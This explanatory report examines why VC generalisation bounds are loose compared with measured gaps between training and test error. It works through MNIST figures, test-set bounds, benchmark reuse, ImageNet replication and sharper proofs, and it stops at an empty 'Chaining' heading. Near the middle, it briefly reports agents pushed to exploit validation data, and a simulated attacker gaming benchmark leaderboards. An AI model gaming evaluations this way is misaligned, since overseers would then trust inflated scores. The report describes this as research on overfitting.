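# Why VC generalisation bounds are loose: complexity terms compared with measured gaps between training and test error

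## Training error, true error and the VC bound

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a trained classifier's error rate on new data, calculated from its error rate on the training data. VC bounds, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, are the classical kind. A VC bound is the training error plus a term that grows with the richness of the set of classifiers available to the learning algorithm and shrinks with the number of training examples. Calculating it requires no knowledge of how the data are generated. In experiments, the error on new data is usually far below the bound, and for modern neural networks the bound often exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate.

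In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) report a typical case. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units each to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, using the standard MNIST images. The network had 2.384 million adjustable parameters and was trained on 55,000 images, or about 43 parameters per image. After training, its error rate on those images was zero to three decimal places. On 10,000 images not used in training, it was 1.5%. The VC bound for this network, in the form given below, is about 1.18.

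A network with more parameters than training examples is called overparameterised, and such networks are common. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) plot the parameter counts of nine well-known image classifiers against the 1.2 million training images of the ImageNet competition. All nine have more parameters than there were images, and the largest has about a thousand times as many.

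### Definitions

In this report, a classifier is a function that assigns a label, 0 or 1, to every possible input. The 0-1 loss of a classifier on an example is 1 if it gives the wrong label and 0 if it gives the right one, so its average loss over a set of examples is the fraction it gets wrong.

The training sample consists of m examples, each an input with its correct label. The theory assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from one fixed probability distribution and no example influences another. The distribution can be anything and need not be known, but new data must come from it too. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. The model's accuracy may change dramatically, and none of the results below would apply to it.

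The training error of a classifier is the fraction of the m training examples that it misclassifies. Its true error is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same distribution. Much of the literature calls these the empirical risk and the true risk. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. The true error depends on an unknown distribution, so experimenters estimate it with the test error, the fraction of held-out examples that the classifier misclassifies. For the MNIST network, the measured gap is 0.015 − 0.000 = 0.015.

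### One fixed classifier, and one chosen from many

Suppose that someone writes down a classifier before seeing any data. Each example then works like a toss of a biased coin, with a mistake as one side and the true error as its probability. The training error is the frequency of mistakes in m tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true error exceeds this frequency by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²). Setting that expression equal to δ, the probability with which the bound may fail, and solving for t gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

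true error ≤ training error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

For m = 2000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.027. It doesn't depend on the classifier, so it is the same for a network with a billion parameters as for a rule with one, as long as the classifier was chosen before the data were seen. Test sets work because a trained network meets this condition for held-out examples. Applied to those examples, the inequality is the simplest test-set bound. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calculates that about 15,000 held-out examples are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the test error and true error differ by no more than 0.01.

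Training violates the condition, because a learning algorithm looks at the examples first and then picks a classifier that does well on them. In an extreme example from Seldin, the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day of the month. There are 2n students, the candidate classifiers are all 2^(2n) ways of assigning "even" or "odd" to them, and the sample contains n students. At least one candidate has zero training error. But the sample covers at most half of the students, and for the others the chosen candidate is no better than a guess, so its expected true error is at least one quarter. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each candidate separately, but it need not hold for a candidate chosen for its low error on the sample.

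The usual remedy is the union bound: the probability that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With M candidates, allow each a probability of failure of δ/M. The probability that even one of them fails is then at most δ, and for all M candidates at once

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

The added term depends on the number of candidates, M, only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly at first. With m = 2000 and δ = 0.05, going from one candidate to a million raises it from 0.027 to 0.065. In the birthday example, however, M is 2^(2n) and the sample size is n, so the term exceeds 0.8 no matter how large n is.

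A guarantee that the training error is close to the true error for every classifier in a class simultaneously is called uniform convergence. Because it covers every candidate, it holds for whichever one the algorithm returns. Bernoulli's theorem shows that the frequency of one event approaches its probability. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) wanted to extend this result to an entire class of events, with every frequency measured on the same sample.

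### The growth function and the VC dimension

Most classes of interest are infinite, which makes the union bound over classifiers useless. Even a rule as simple as "label 1 if the measurement is at least a, and 0 otherwise" has infinitely many versions, one for each threshold a. But two thresholds that fall between the same neighbouring sample points label the whole sample identically, so they have the same training error. The bound can therefore use the number of different labellings instead of the number of classifiers.

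The growth function τ(m) is the largest number of different labellings that the classifiers in a class can give to a set of m points. For thresholds on a line, τ(m) is m + 1, because the threshold can lie to the left of all m distinct points, in one of the m − 1 gaps between them, or to the right of them all. Thresholds can therefore produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings of ten points.

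A class shatters a set of m points if it can label them in all 2^m possible ways. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because a single point can get either label, but of two points the left one can never get 1 while the right one gets 0. Petersen and Zech find a VC dimension of 2 for intervals on the line (label 1 inside, 0 outside), since no interval contains the outer two of three points but not the middle one.

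Linear classifiers in the plane, which assign 1 to one side of a straight line and 0 to the other, have VC dimension 3. They can label any three points that do not lie on one line in all eight possible ways, but there is no set of four points that they can label in all sixteen. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, and if one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. Linear classifiers with n input variables have VC dimension n + 1.

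Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the definition is asymmetric. One shattered set of d points proves that the VC dimension is at least d, but proving an upper bound requires an argument about every possible set. The VC dimension therefore depends on the worst-case position of the points, as does the growth function.

For linear classifiers on n inputs, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, n + 1 (n weights and an offset). This equality does not hold for all classes. For example, the class that labels a number x by the sign of sin(ax) has one parameter, a, but its VC dimension is infinite, because a fast enough oscillation can match any pattern of labels on any number of suitably placed points.

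The link between the two quantities is the Sauer-Shelah lemma. If a class has VC dimension d, then for every m

τ(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of m. For m ≥ d the sum is at most (em/d)^d, with e = 2.718…. For thresholds the sum is 1 + m, which is exactly right. For lines in the plane and four points it is 15, against a true maximum of 14.

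Seldin proves the lemma by setting one of the m points aside. Each labelling of the other m − 1 points extends to the last point in one way or in both ways. The total number of labellings is the number of distinct labellings of the m − 1 points plus the number of those that extend both ways. The labellings of the m − 1 points shatter at most d points. Those that extend both ways shatter at most d − 1, because adding the last point to any set they shatter gives a larger set that is also shattered. The maximum for m points and dimension d is therefore at most the maximum for m − 1 and d plus the maximum for m − 1 and d − 1. Binomial coefficients follow the same rule in Pascal's triangle, so the lemma's sum follows by induction.

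The growth function doubles with every additional point up to m = d, but beyond d it grows only like a power of m. A class with d = 50 can label 4,000 points in at most about 10^117 of the roughly 10^1204 possible ways. Although 10^117 is still enormous, the bound depends on its logarithm.

### The bound

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had their results in draft in July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. The version used from here on is one that Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, call "Vapnik's pessimistic bound". With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

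true error ≤ training error + 1/m + √( (ln 4τ(2m) + ln(1/δ)) / m )

where τ(2m) is at most (2em/d)^d if d is no larger than 2m. Everything to the right of the training error is the complexity term. It resembles the finite-class formula, with 4τ(2m) in place of the number of candidates M. The growth function appears at 2m because the proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size.

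Leboeuf and colleagues compute an example with m = 2000, d = 50, δ = 0.05 and a training error of zero. By their estimate, a VC dimension of 50 is about right for a medium-sized decision tree and small for a neural network. Here 2em/d is 217.5, and 50 times its logarithm is 269.1. Adding ln 4 = 1.4 and ln 20 = 3.0 gives 273.5. Dividing by 2000 gives 0.1367, whose square root is 0.3698, and 1/m adds another 0.0005. The true error is therefore at most 0.370. The growth function contributes over 98% of the quantity under the root, and demanding more confidence by reducing δ to 0.001 raises the bound only to 0.373.

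Textbooks state the theorem with different constants, so we need to choose one version. For the same m, d and δ, the complexity term is 0.51 in Petersen and Zech and 1.29 in Seldin.

The figure of 1.18 for the MNIST network comes from the same formula. According to Dziugaite and Roy, the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least its number of parameters, which here is 2.384 million. Twice the sample size, 2m, is only 110,000, so the class shatters some set of 2m points and τ(2m) equals 2^(2m). The square root is then √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18 plus a negligible remainder. No class can give a larger value, since 2m points have at most 2^(2m) labellings. A network ten times larger would get the same 1.18, and a class of infinite VC dimension gets it at every sample size.

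If a classifier makes no mistakes at all on the training sample, a different form is available. Leboeuf and colleagues derive it as a special case of their own bound, and with an imaginary sample of size m it is

true error ≤ (2/m) · ( ln 4τ(2m) + ln(1/δ) )

This bound has no square root, so apart from a logarithm it shrinks like d/m rather than √(d/m). Zhao explains that, for a finite class, the general bound has to allow for random fluctuation in the training error of every classifier, whereas this one only has to rule out a bad classifier making no training errors. A classifier with true error ε classifies m independent examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). In the example, the bound drops from 0.370 to 0.273.

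The table gives the limits on the true error for other sample sizes, with d = 50, δ = 0.05 and a training error of zero.

| Training examples m | One classifier fixed in advance | VC bound, general form | VC bound, zero-error form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.641 | 0.817 |
| 2,000 | 0.027 | 0.370 | 0.273 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.188 | 0.071 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.009 |

At 500 examples, the zero-error form of the bound is weaker than the general form. The two cross when both are about one half, and with more examples the zero-error form is smaller. At 100,000 examples it is about one seventh as large as the general form.

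### A loose bound and a false one

The VC bound requires the class of classifiers to be fixed before anyone looks at the data. For any probability distribution, including one designed to make learning as hard as possible, the inequality then holds for every classifier in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. The failure probability therefore applies to samples, not to individual classifiers. With δ = 0.05, at most one sample in twenty is so unrepresentative that some classifier in the class exceeds its limit. The theorem assumes nothing about the learning algorithm, so the guarantee is the same for a careful algorithm and for one that searches the class for the classifier with the largest gap between training and true error.

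The VC bound is an upper limit on true error, so a small measured gap between training and test error does not contradict it, however small the gap is. If the limit is 0.370, a classifier with a training error of zero satisfies it whether its true error is 0.02 or 0.35. To show that the bound is false, one would have to draw many samples from one distribution and find that in more than a fraction δ of them some classifier had a true error above its limit. Since the theorem has a proof, that could only happen if an assumption failed, for instance because the examples were not independent.

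A small gap can show that the bound is loose. The slack of a bound is how far it lies above the quantity it bounds. For the classifier with a true error of 0.02, the slack is 0.35. A bound is vacuous if it is no better than a trivial one, such as the statement that an error rate is at most 1. The bound of 1.18 for the MNIST network is vacuous, since it would also hold for a network that misclassified every new image.

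A large upper bound on the error does not show that a network will fail to learn. Petersen and Zech make this point about some architectures in practical use, for which the theory seems to suggest that learning should be impossible. Zhao likewise rejects the conclusion that VC theory is wrong, arguing that a class can be learned under every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. On this view, the bound of 1.18 is uninformative for the network with a test error of 0.015.

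## How a bound is compared with a measured gap

Comparing a bound with a measured gap requires knowing how precise the gap is. The training error is a count over a known sample and has no uncertainty, so all the uncertainty in the gap comes from the test error.

### The test-set bound

Take a classifier with true error p and n held-out examples that played no part in training it. The number of mistakes it makes on them follows the binomial distribution. As Hsu (2023) notes in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, the test error then has mean p, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). The probability of k mistakes or fewer is

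Bin(n, k, p) = C(n,0)(1 − p)^n + C(n,1) p(1 − p)^(n−1) + … + C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

This probability falls as p rises. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) defines the test-set bound, given k observed mistakes, as the largest p for which Bin(n, k, p) is at least δ. The bound falls below the true error only if the classifier made so few mistakes that a count that low or lower had a probability below δ, and this happens with probability less than δ. Langford calls the bound "essentially, perfectly tight". Unless the true error is very small, the bound fails on a fraction δ of samples, apart from a small discrepancy because k is a whole number.

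The earlier Hoeffding version, with margin √(ln(1/δ)/2n), is simpler and weaker. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 20/20,000) ≈ 0.0122. So with 10,000 held-out examples, the true error is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the test error, at 95% confidence. A two-sided bound replaces ln 20 with ln 40 and gives ±1.4 points.

| Mistakes in 10,000 | Test error | Exact upper limit | Hoeffding upper limit |
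|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0122 |
| 150 | 0.015 | 0.0172 | 0.0272 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.5083 | 0.5122 |

The Hoeffding margin is the same in every row, but the exact margin shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.03. Langford explains in *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds* that Hoeffding's inequality in effect assumes the largest variance a binomial can have, which occurs at p = 1/2. Useful classifiers have error rates far below 1/2. With small test sets, the difference is visible even at high error rates. For 38 mistakes in 100 examples and 90% confidence, Langford gets an interval of 0.26 to 0.50 from Hoeffding and 0.30 to 0.47 from the exact calculation. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting two estimated standard deviations can fail badly when the error rate is low. If a classifier makes no mistakes on the test set, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval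 has zero width.

The second row of the table shows the MNIST network from the previous section, which has a test error of 1.5%. A two-sided exact interval for its true error is about 1.3% to 1.8%. Because its training error is zero, the same interval applies to its generalisation gap.

The test-set bound is the standard against which every other bound is judged. Anyone with 10,000 spare images can use them to bound this network's true error at 0.0172, but those images must be kept out of training. Langford points out that for some combinations of algorithm and problem, moving the held-out examples into the training set would reduce the true error from 0.5 to 0. *The State of Tight Bounds*, a post on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, recommends held-out data for judging a classifier. It values bounds computed from training data for the insight they give into learning and for their use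 in designing algorithms. Some of the tightest bounds for neural networks combine the two approaches, with part of the data held out.

### Four measures of slack

There are at least four ways to express how far a complexity term lies above a measured gap:

- the difference between the term and the gap;
- the ratio of the term to the gap;
- the number of training examples at which the term would shrink to the measured gap, with the VC dimension unchanged;
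- the natural logarithm of the number of classifiers that the bound counts, which for a VC bound is the number of labellings, τ(2m).

The table applies them to four cases, using the general form of the VC bound with δ = 0.05. The first two rows use assumed gaps for illustration. The third row is the MNIST network, with its VC dimension set equal to its number of parameters. The fourth is a network ten times larger with the same gap.

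| Case | Term | Gap | Difference | Ratio | Examples needed | Log of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 50, m = 2,000 | 0.370 | 0.05 | 0.320 | 7.4 | 202,000 | 269 |
| d = 50, m = 100,000 | 0.0685 | 0.007 | 0.0615 | 9.8 | 14.7 million | 465 |
| d = 2.384 million, m = 55,000 | 1.18 | 0.015 | 1.16 | 78 | 1.3 × 10^11 | 76,246 |
| d = 23.84 million, m = 55,000 | 1.18 | 0.015 | 1.16 | 78 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 76,246 |

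Which bound is looser depends on the measure. The bound in the second row is five times as good as the one in the first by difference, but worse by ratio. Between the third and fourth rows, three of the measures stay the same and the other grows tenfold.

The last two rows are so close because the VC term stays at √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18 once d reaches 2m. Against a gap of 0.05, the ratio is therefore about 24, whether the network has a million parameters or a billion. Better constants are less likely to repair the bound than this ratio suggests, because a network with d = 10^7 would need about 40 billion training examples for the term to fall to 0.05.

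Saturation also means that adding data does not improve the bound at first. Without the small terms, the VC term falls below 1 only when there are about 2.7 training examples per unit of VC dimension. The MNIST network would need 6.4 million images, more than a hundred times as many as it was trained on, before the bound gave any information about its error.

The number of examples needed for a given term follows from the formula. Suppose that the target is 0.02. Leaving out 1/m and the terms for confidence, which matter little here, the requirement is

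d · ln(2em/d) / m = 0.02² = 0.0004

Only the ratio m/d appears in this equation. Trying m/d = 30,000 gives ln(2e × 30,000) = ln(163,097) = 12.00, and 12.00/30,000 = 0.0004, as required. A term of 0.02 therefore needs about 30,000 examples per unit of VC dimension. That is 1.5 million examples for d = 50 and 3 × 10^11 for d = 10^7, which is 250,000 times the size of the ImageNet training set. Langford criticises such bounds in general for requiring more examples than experiments show to be necessary.

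The ratio looks mild because the complexity term grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labellings counted. For a network trained on 50,000 examples with a gap of 0.05, the VC formula would return the measured gap if it counted about 10^52 labellings, but the saturated bound counts about 10^30,103. In the first row of the table, the formula would have to count fewer than two, because with 2,000 examples the confidence allowance and the constants alone come to 0.047, which is nearly the whole gap.

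No single measure suits every purpose. Someone who wants a guarantee cares about the difference, because it is the amount of error that the bound fails to exclude. The ratio is meaningless when the measured gap is zero or negative, which can happen by chance on a small test set. The logarithm of the count is most useful for finding where the slack comes from, because it separates the richness of the class from the sample size.

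### Tightness and tracking

A bound is tight if it is close to the true error. It tracks the true error if the two rise and fall together, for instance when someone changes the architecture or trains on harder data. A bound can have one property without the other. A formula that always returned 30 times the true error would be vacuous for most classifiers, but its values would put them in the right order. A constant bound of 0.10 on classifiers with errors between 0.05 and 0.09 is fairly tight but can't be used to rank them.

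In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) list seven requirements for a theory that predicts the error of neural networks. The first four concern tracking and the fifth concerns tightness. The table gives their assessment of the VC bound.

| The predicted error should | VC bound |
|---|---|
| follow the complexity of the data | It has the same value for every dataset of a given size. |
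| fall with training-set size as the true error does | It falls, but at a rate that is the same for every dataset. |
| capture differences between architectures | It grows with the number of parameters, while the measured error tends to fall or stay level. |
| capture differences between training algorithms | It depends on the algorithm only through the class of classifiers. |
| be close to the true error, and at least below 100% | It is typically vacuous for modern networks. |
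| be efficient to compute | The exact VC dimension of a network is intractable, but good approximations are easy to compute. |
| be rigorous | It has a proof with minimal assumptions. |

How much each requirement matters depends on what the bound is used for. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that an engineer choosing between architectures needs the third requirement, while someone deciding whether to collect more data needs the second. Other researchers have correlated dozens of complexity measures with measured gaps to test how well the measures track them.

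The simplest way to show that the VC bound does not track the gap is to randomise the labels. If coin flips replace the labels of the MNIST images and the network still fits all of them, its true error on new coin flips is one half, so the gap rises from 0.015 to 0.5. The VC term is still 1.18, because neither m nor d has changed. The ratio of the VC term to the gap drops from 78 to 2.4, which makes the bound look much tighter even though it is unchanged and the network generalises worse.

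A tight bound is guaranteed to track the true error to a limited extent. If a bound holds for every candidate classifier and is never more than s above the true error, then the candidate with the lowest bound has a true error at most s above that of the best candidate. This is because its true error is at most its bound, which is at most the best candidate's bound, which is at most the best candidate's true error plus s. Choosing the classifier with the lowest bound therefore works well when s = 0.01 but is worthless when s = 1.16. In the comments on *The State of Tight Bounds*, a practitioner objected that training-set bounds, plotted against a setting of the learning algorithm, often have a different shape from the true error, so minimising them is misleading. The reply was that this can happen, but how far wrong the minimisation can go depends on how loose the bound is.

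### Repeated use of one test set

The test-set bound assumes that nobody used the test examples to choose the classifier. In practice, researchers evaluate thousands of models on the same test set and use the scores to design the next ones. If they had fixed all the models in advance, the union bound would account for this reuse with a modestly wider margin. For a thousand models and 10,000 test examples, the Hoeffding margin would rise from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

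When models are designed in response to earlier scores, the union bound must cover every model that any sequence of scores could have led to. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, summarise the theory. In the worst case, the test set must grow like √k to estimate the errors of k such models, whereas growth like ln k is enough for models fixed in advance. A leaderboard that reports only convincing improvements on the best score so far avoids the √k growth. Blum and Hardt, who proved that result, suggested that researchers who react mainly to clear records get the same protection without intending to.

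The measured effect of reusing a test set is usually small. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random settings of the training procedure and compared the setting that scored best on a separate validation set with the one that scored best on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and by up to 2.8 points on language tasks with only a few thousand examples. Tuning every model on the test set did not change which model came top on any of the five benchmarks. Their search was random, and they acknowledge that a search guided by earlier scores could overfit more.

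Machine-learning competitions provide similar evidence. Kaggle, which hosts such contests, ranks entrants on public test data during a contest and on private data at the end. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, reports that public scores were remarkably good indicators of the private ranking.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested one explanation, that successful models have short descriptions. An AI agent developed models using scores from a validation set. A second agent, which had the training data but no access to the validation set, then tried to reproduce each result from a prompt of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It largely succeeded across eight datasets. There are far fewer short prompts than possible models, so the union bound has to cover fewer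 candidates. When the researchers pushed agents to exploit the validation data, the resulting gains disappeared in the reproductions.

Deliberate attacks can create a large gap between scores on reused data and scores on held-out data. Allouah and Duchi simulated an attacker who makes up to 32,768 submissions to benchmarks that score language models on several tasks. The attacker saw task-by-task results, but only for submissions that no earlier submission had beaten on every task. In the worst tenth of trials, the two scores differed by at least 8.4 points, averaged over four benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development comes close to this situation.

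### Test data from a slightly different source

A fresh test set from the same distribution would remove the problem of reuse. By 2019, image classification researchers had been tuning models on the same test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

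Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the drop in accuracy on the new test sets: overfitting to the old test set, a difference between the old and new distributions, and chance in drawing the new sample. Chance was too small to explain the drop, since a test set of 10,000 images gives the accuracy to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the order of the models hardly changed. If overfitting had caused the drop, later models, which had been through more rounds of tuning, should have gained little on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, although they could not exclude a form of overfitting that affects every model equally.

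Their three new ImageNet test sets supported this. They had asked crowd workers whether each image showed the object in its label, and they built the sets with different levels of agreement. Average accuracy differed from that on the original test set by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points, although all three sets contained correctly labelled images from the same pool.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later explained why the version meant to match the original was harder. Recht's team had matched old and new images by the share of workers who accepted the label, estimated from as few as ten workers per image. The new candidates were generally less clear than the original images, which had already been selected, so a new image's high score was more likely to be due to luck. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image,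 the average share was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the matched new ones. After correcting for this bias, they could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop.

A drop of this kind shows how far a measured gap can move when the source of the data changes slightly. It is not a generalisation gap as defined here, because the new images come from a different distribution. Such a shift hardly affects a comparison with the VC term, which would still be about nine times the MNIST network's gap after 11.7 points were added to that gap. But it could make a valid bound look false if the bound lies within a few points of the test error.

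## Looseness from the proof: constants and logarithms

In the example with m = 2,000, d = 50, δ = 0.05 and no training errors, the VC bound is 0.370. Part of that figure comes from the proof rather than the class of classifiers, because several steps replace an exact probability or count with a larger, more convenient one. A more careful proof can remove this part without new assumptions about the data.

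### The steps of the proof

Two classifiers that label the training sample identically can still have different true errors, so it is not enough to count labellings of the training sample. The proof introduces a ghost sample, a second, imaginary sample of m examples from the same distribution. If a classifier's true error is well above its training error, its error on the ghost sample probably will be too, so the proof can compare errors on two finite samples.

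Seldin makes this replacement as follows. Suppose some classifier's true error is at least ε above its training error. With probability at least one half, its error on the ghost sample is no more than ε/2 below its true error, and so at least ε/2 above its training error. The probability of a gap of at least ε is therefore at most twice the probability that some classifier's errors on the two samples differ by at least ε/2.

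Halving ε makes the bound much looser, because the later steps depend on ε². Leboeuf and colleagues avoid the halving by using a theorem of Greenberg and Mohri, which states that the number of mistakes on the ghost sample reaches its expected value with probability above one quarter, provided that the true error exceeds 1/m. The factor of 2 becomes 4, but ε is unchanged. In the example, the 4 contributes only 1.4 to the 273.5 under the square root.

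The next step in the proof, the shuffle, does not loosen the bound, because drawing two samples of m examples is equivalent to drawing a pool of 2m and splitting it at random into two halves. Once the pool is fixed, only the split is random. Each classifier makes a fixed number of mistakes on the pool, and the proof needs to limit how unevenly the split can divide them between the halves.

On a fixed pool the class has at most τ(2m) labellings, so the proof can now apply the union bound, adding up the probabilities that each labelling has a large difference in error between the halves. This step loosens the bound the most. With a single labelling the complexity term in the example would be 0.047, and with the full count it is 0.370. The sum ignores that similar labellings tend to have large differences on the same splits of the pool, and τ(2m) is the count for the worst possible pool.

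For each labelling, the proof needs the probability that the errors split unevenly between the two halves of the pool. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the exact value, but most proofs use a simpler exponential bound. In Seldin's version, if the error rates of the two halves differ by ε/2, each is ε/4 from the pool's average. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by e^(−2m(ε/4)²), or e^(−mε²/8). This bound doesn't account for the training sample being half of the pool, which halves the variance of its error rate.

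A sharper limit takes the halved variance into account. Bottou (2014), in *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate*, gives an approximate form of it. If ν is the classifier's error rate on the pool, then except with probability η the halves differ by no more than about

√( 4ν(1 − ν) · ln(2/η) / m )

Vapnik's bound, like the Hoeffding version of the test-set bound, in effect assumes the largest variance, which occurs at ν = 1/2, where the factor 4ν(1 − ν) is 1. For a classifier that errs on 5% of the pool, the factor is 0.19, and the square root is 44% of its value at ν = 1/2.

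The last step replaces τ(2m) with a formula. In the example, the natural logarithm is 265.9 for the Sauer-Shelah sum and 269.1 for the simpler (2em/d)^d, a difference that changes the complexity term by only 0.002. Seldin uses a cruder formula, (2m)^d + 1, whose logarithm is 414.7.

These choices explain why textbook versions of the theorem differ so much. Each row of the table below includes the changes from the rows above it.

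| Version of the proof | Complexity term |
|---|---|
| Seldin's theorem | 1.29 |
| Count labellings with (2em/d)^d | 1.04 |
| Keep ε whole in the ghost-sample step | 0.52 |
| Use the variance of an even split | 0.370 |

Versions with the larger constants are still in use. For linear classifiers, *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses one with a factor of 8 under the square root, caps it at 1, and describes it as intentionally conservative in small samples. In the example, this version would give 1.05 before capping. Whether "the VC bound" is vacuous on a small dataset may therefore depend on which version the researcher used.

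Bottou leaves out the ghost-sample step. He bounds the difference between training and test error over random splits of one fixed dataset, which is close to what experimenters measure. Exact tail probabilities and a measured count of labellings can then replace the approximations. Two sources of inaccuracy remain that better constants don't reduce: the guarantee covers every classifier in the class, and the union bound adds up overlapping events.

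### Keeping the exact probability

Leboeuf and colleagues keep the hypergeometric probability exact and let the ghost sample have any size m'. Suppose that a classifier makes k mistakes on the training sample and K on the pool of m + m' examples. Let Hyp(k, m, K, m + m') be the probability that a random choice of m examples from the pool contains k mistakes or fewer. This probability falls as K rises. Let K* be the smallest K for which

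Hyp(k, m, K, m + m') ≤ δ / 4τ(m + m')

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class then has

true error ≤ (K* − 1 − k) / m'

or 1/m' if that is larger. They call this the hypergeometric tail inversion bound. It extends the test-set bound from the previous section, which inverts a binomial tail for one fixed classifier, to a whole class. The right-hand side depends on the number of training errors in whatever way the exact probabilities dictate, and need not be the training error plus a fixed term.

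In the example, with no training errors and a ghost sample of 2,000, a classifier that makes K mistakes on the pool must make them all in the ghost half. The chance of this is the product of (2,000 − i)/(4,000 − i) for i from 0 to K − 1, which falls faster than 2^(−K) as K rises. This chance has to be at most δ/(4τ(4,000)), or about e^(−273.5). The smallest K that meets this limit is 368, so the bound is 367/2,000, or 0.184.

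Changing the size of the ghost sample improves the bound further. The error on a larger ghost sample fluctuates less, so it estimates the true error better, but a larger pool also has more labellings. For the example, Leboeuf and colleagues find that the best size is 6,970, which lowers the bound to 0.165. When the training error is below about 10%, the best ghost sample is roughly four times the size of the training sample, and in some cases almost a hundred times. Across 880 combinations of m, d, δ and training error, choosing the best size instead of m' = m lowered the bound by 8.5% on average, and by 10.3% when there were no training errors. The size has to be chosen before the training errors are counted, but the choice can be based on a guess of how many there will be.

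The whole improvement from 0.370 to 0.165 breaks down as follows.

| Form of the bound | Limit on the true error |
|---|---|
| General form | 0.370 |
| Zero-error form | 0.273 |
| Exact tail, ghost sample of 2,000 | 0.184 |
| Exact tail, ghost sample of 6,970 | 0.165 |

Nearly half of the gain comes from switching to the zero-error form, which improves the rate but applies only when the classifier makes no training errors. With a training error of 10% and equal samples, the exact tail reduces the complexity term only from 0.370 to about 0.31.

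### Catoni's bound and the relative-deviation bound

Leboeuf and colleagues compare their result with two other bounds that also adjust to the training error. The table shows all four for the same example.

| Bound | Limit | Treatment of the tail | Ghost sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergeometric tail inversion | 0.165 | Exact | 6,970 |
| Catoni | 0.300 | Approximation based on the variance p(1 − p) | 32,000 |
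| Vapnik, general form | 0.370 | Largest possible variance | 2,000 |
| Vapnik, relative deviation | 0.547 | Gap measured against the square root of the true error | 2,000 |

Vapnik's relative-deviation bound limits the gap divided by the square root of the true error. When there are no training errors, it shrinks as d/m, like the zero-error form, but its constant is exactly twice as large, so it gives 0.547 instead of 0.273. With d = 50 and no training errors, it is tighter than the general form only above about 5,000 examples.

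Catoni (2004), in *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis Bounds*, had already allowed a ghost sample of any size, which he calls a shadow sample. He also replaced the worst-case variance with p(1 − p), where p is the classifier's true error. At zero training errors, his approximation still loses about a factor of two, because for small p it puts the probability of no mistakes in m examples at about e^(−mp/2), while the exact probability is about e^(−mp). This loss accounts for most of the difference between 0.300 and 0.165.

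Catoni's example has m = 1,000, d = 10, δ = 0.01 and a training error of 20%. Vapnik's relative-deviation bound is just above 0.610, which is worse than a coin flip. Catoni's method gives 0.516 with only a larger ghost sample, 0.460 with only the sharper variance, and about 0.425 with both. A further refinement lowers this to 0.421. However, relative deviation is a weak comparison at this training error. The general form of Vapnik's bound gives 0.464, so Catoni's method improves on the better of the two classical bounds by about 0.04.

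### Chaining

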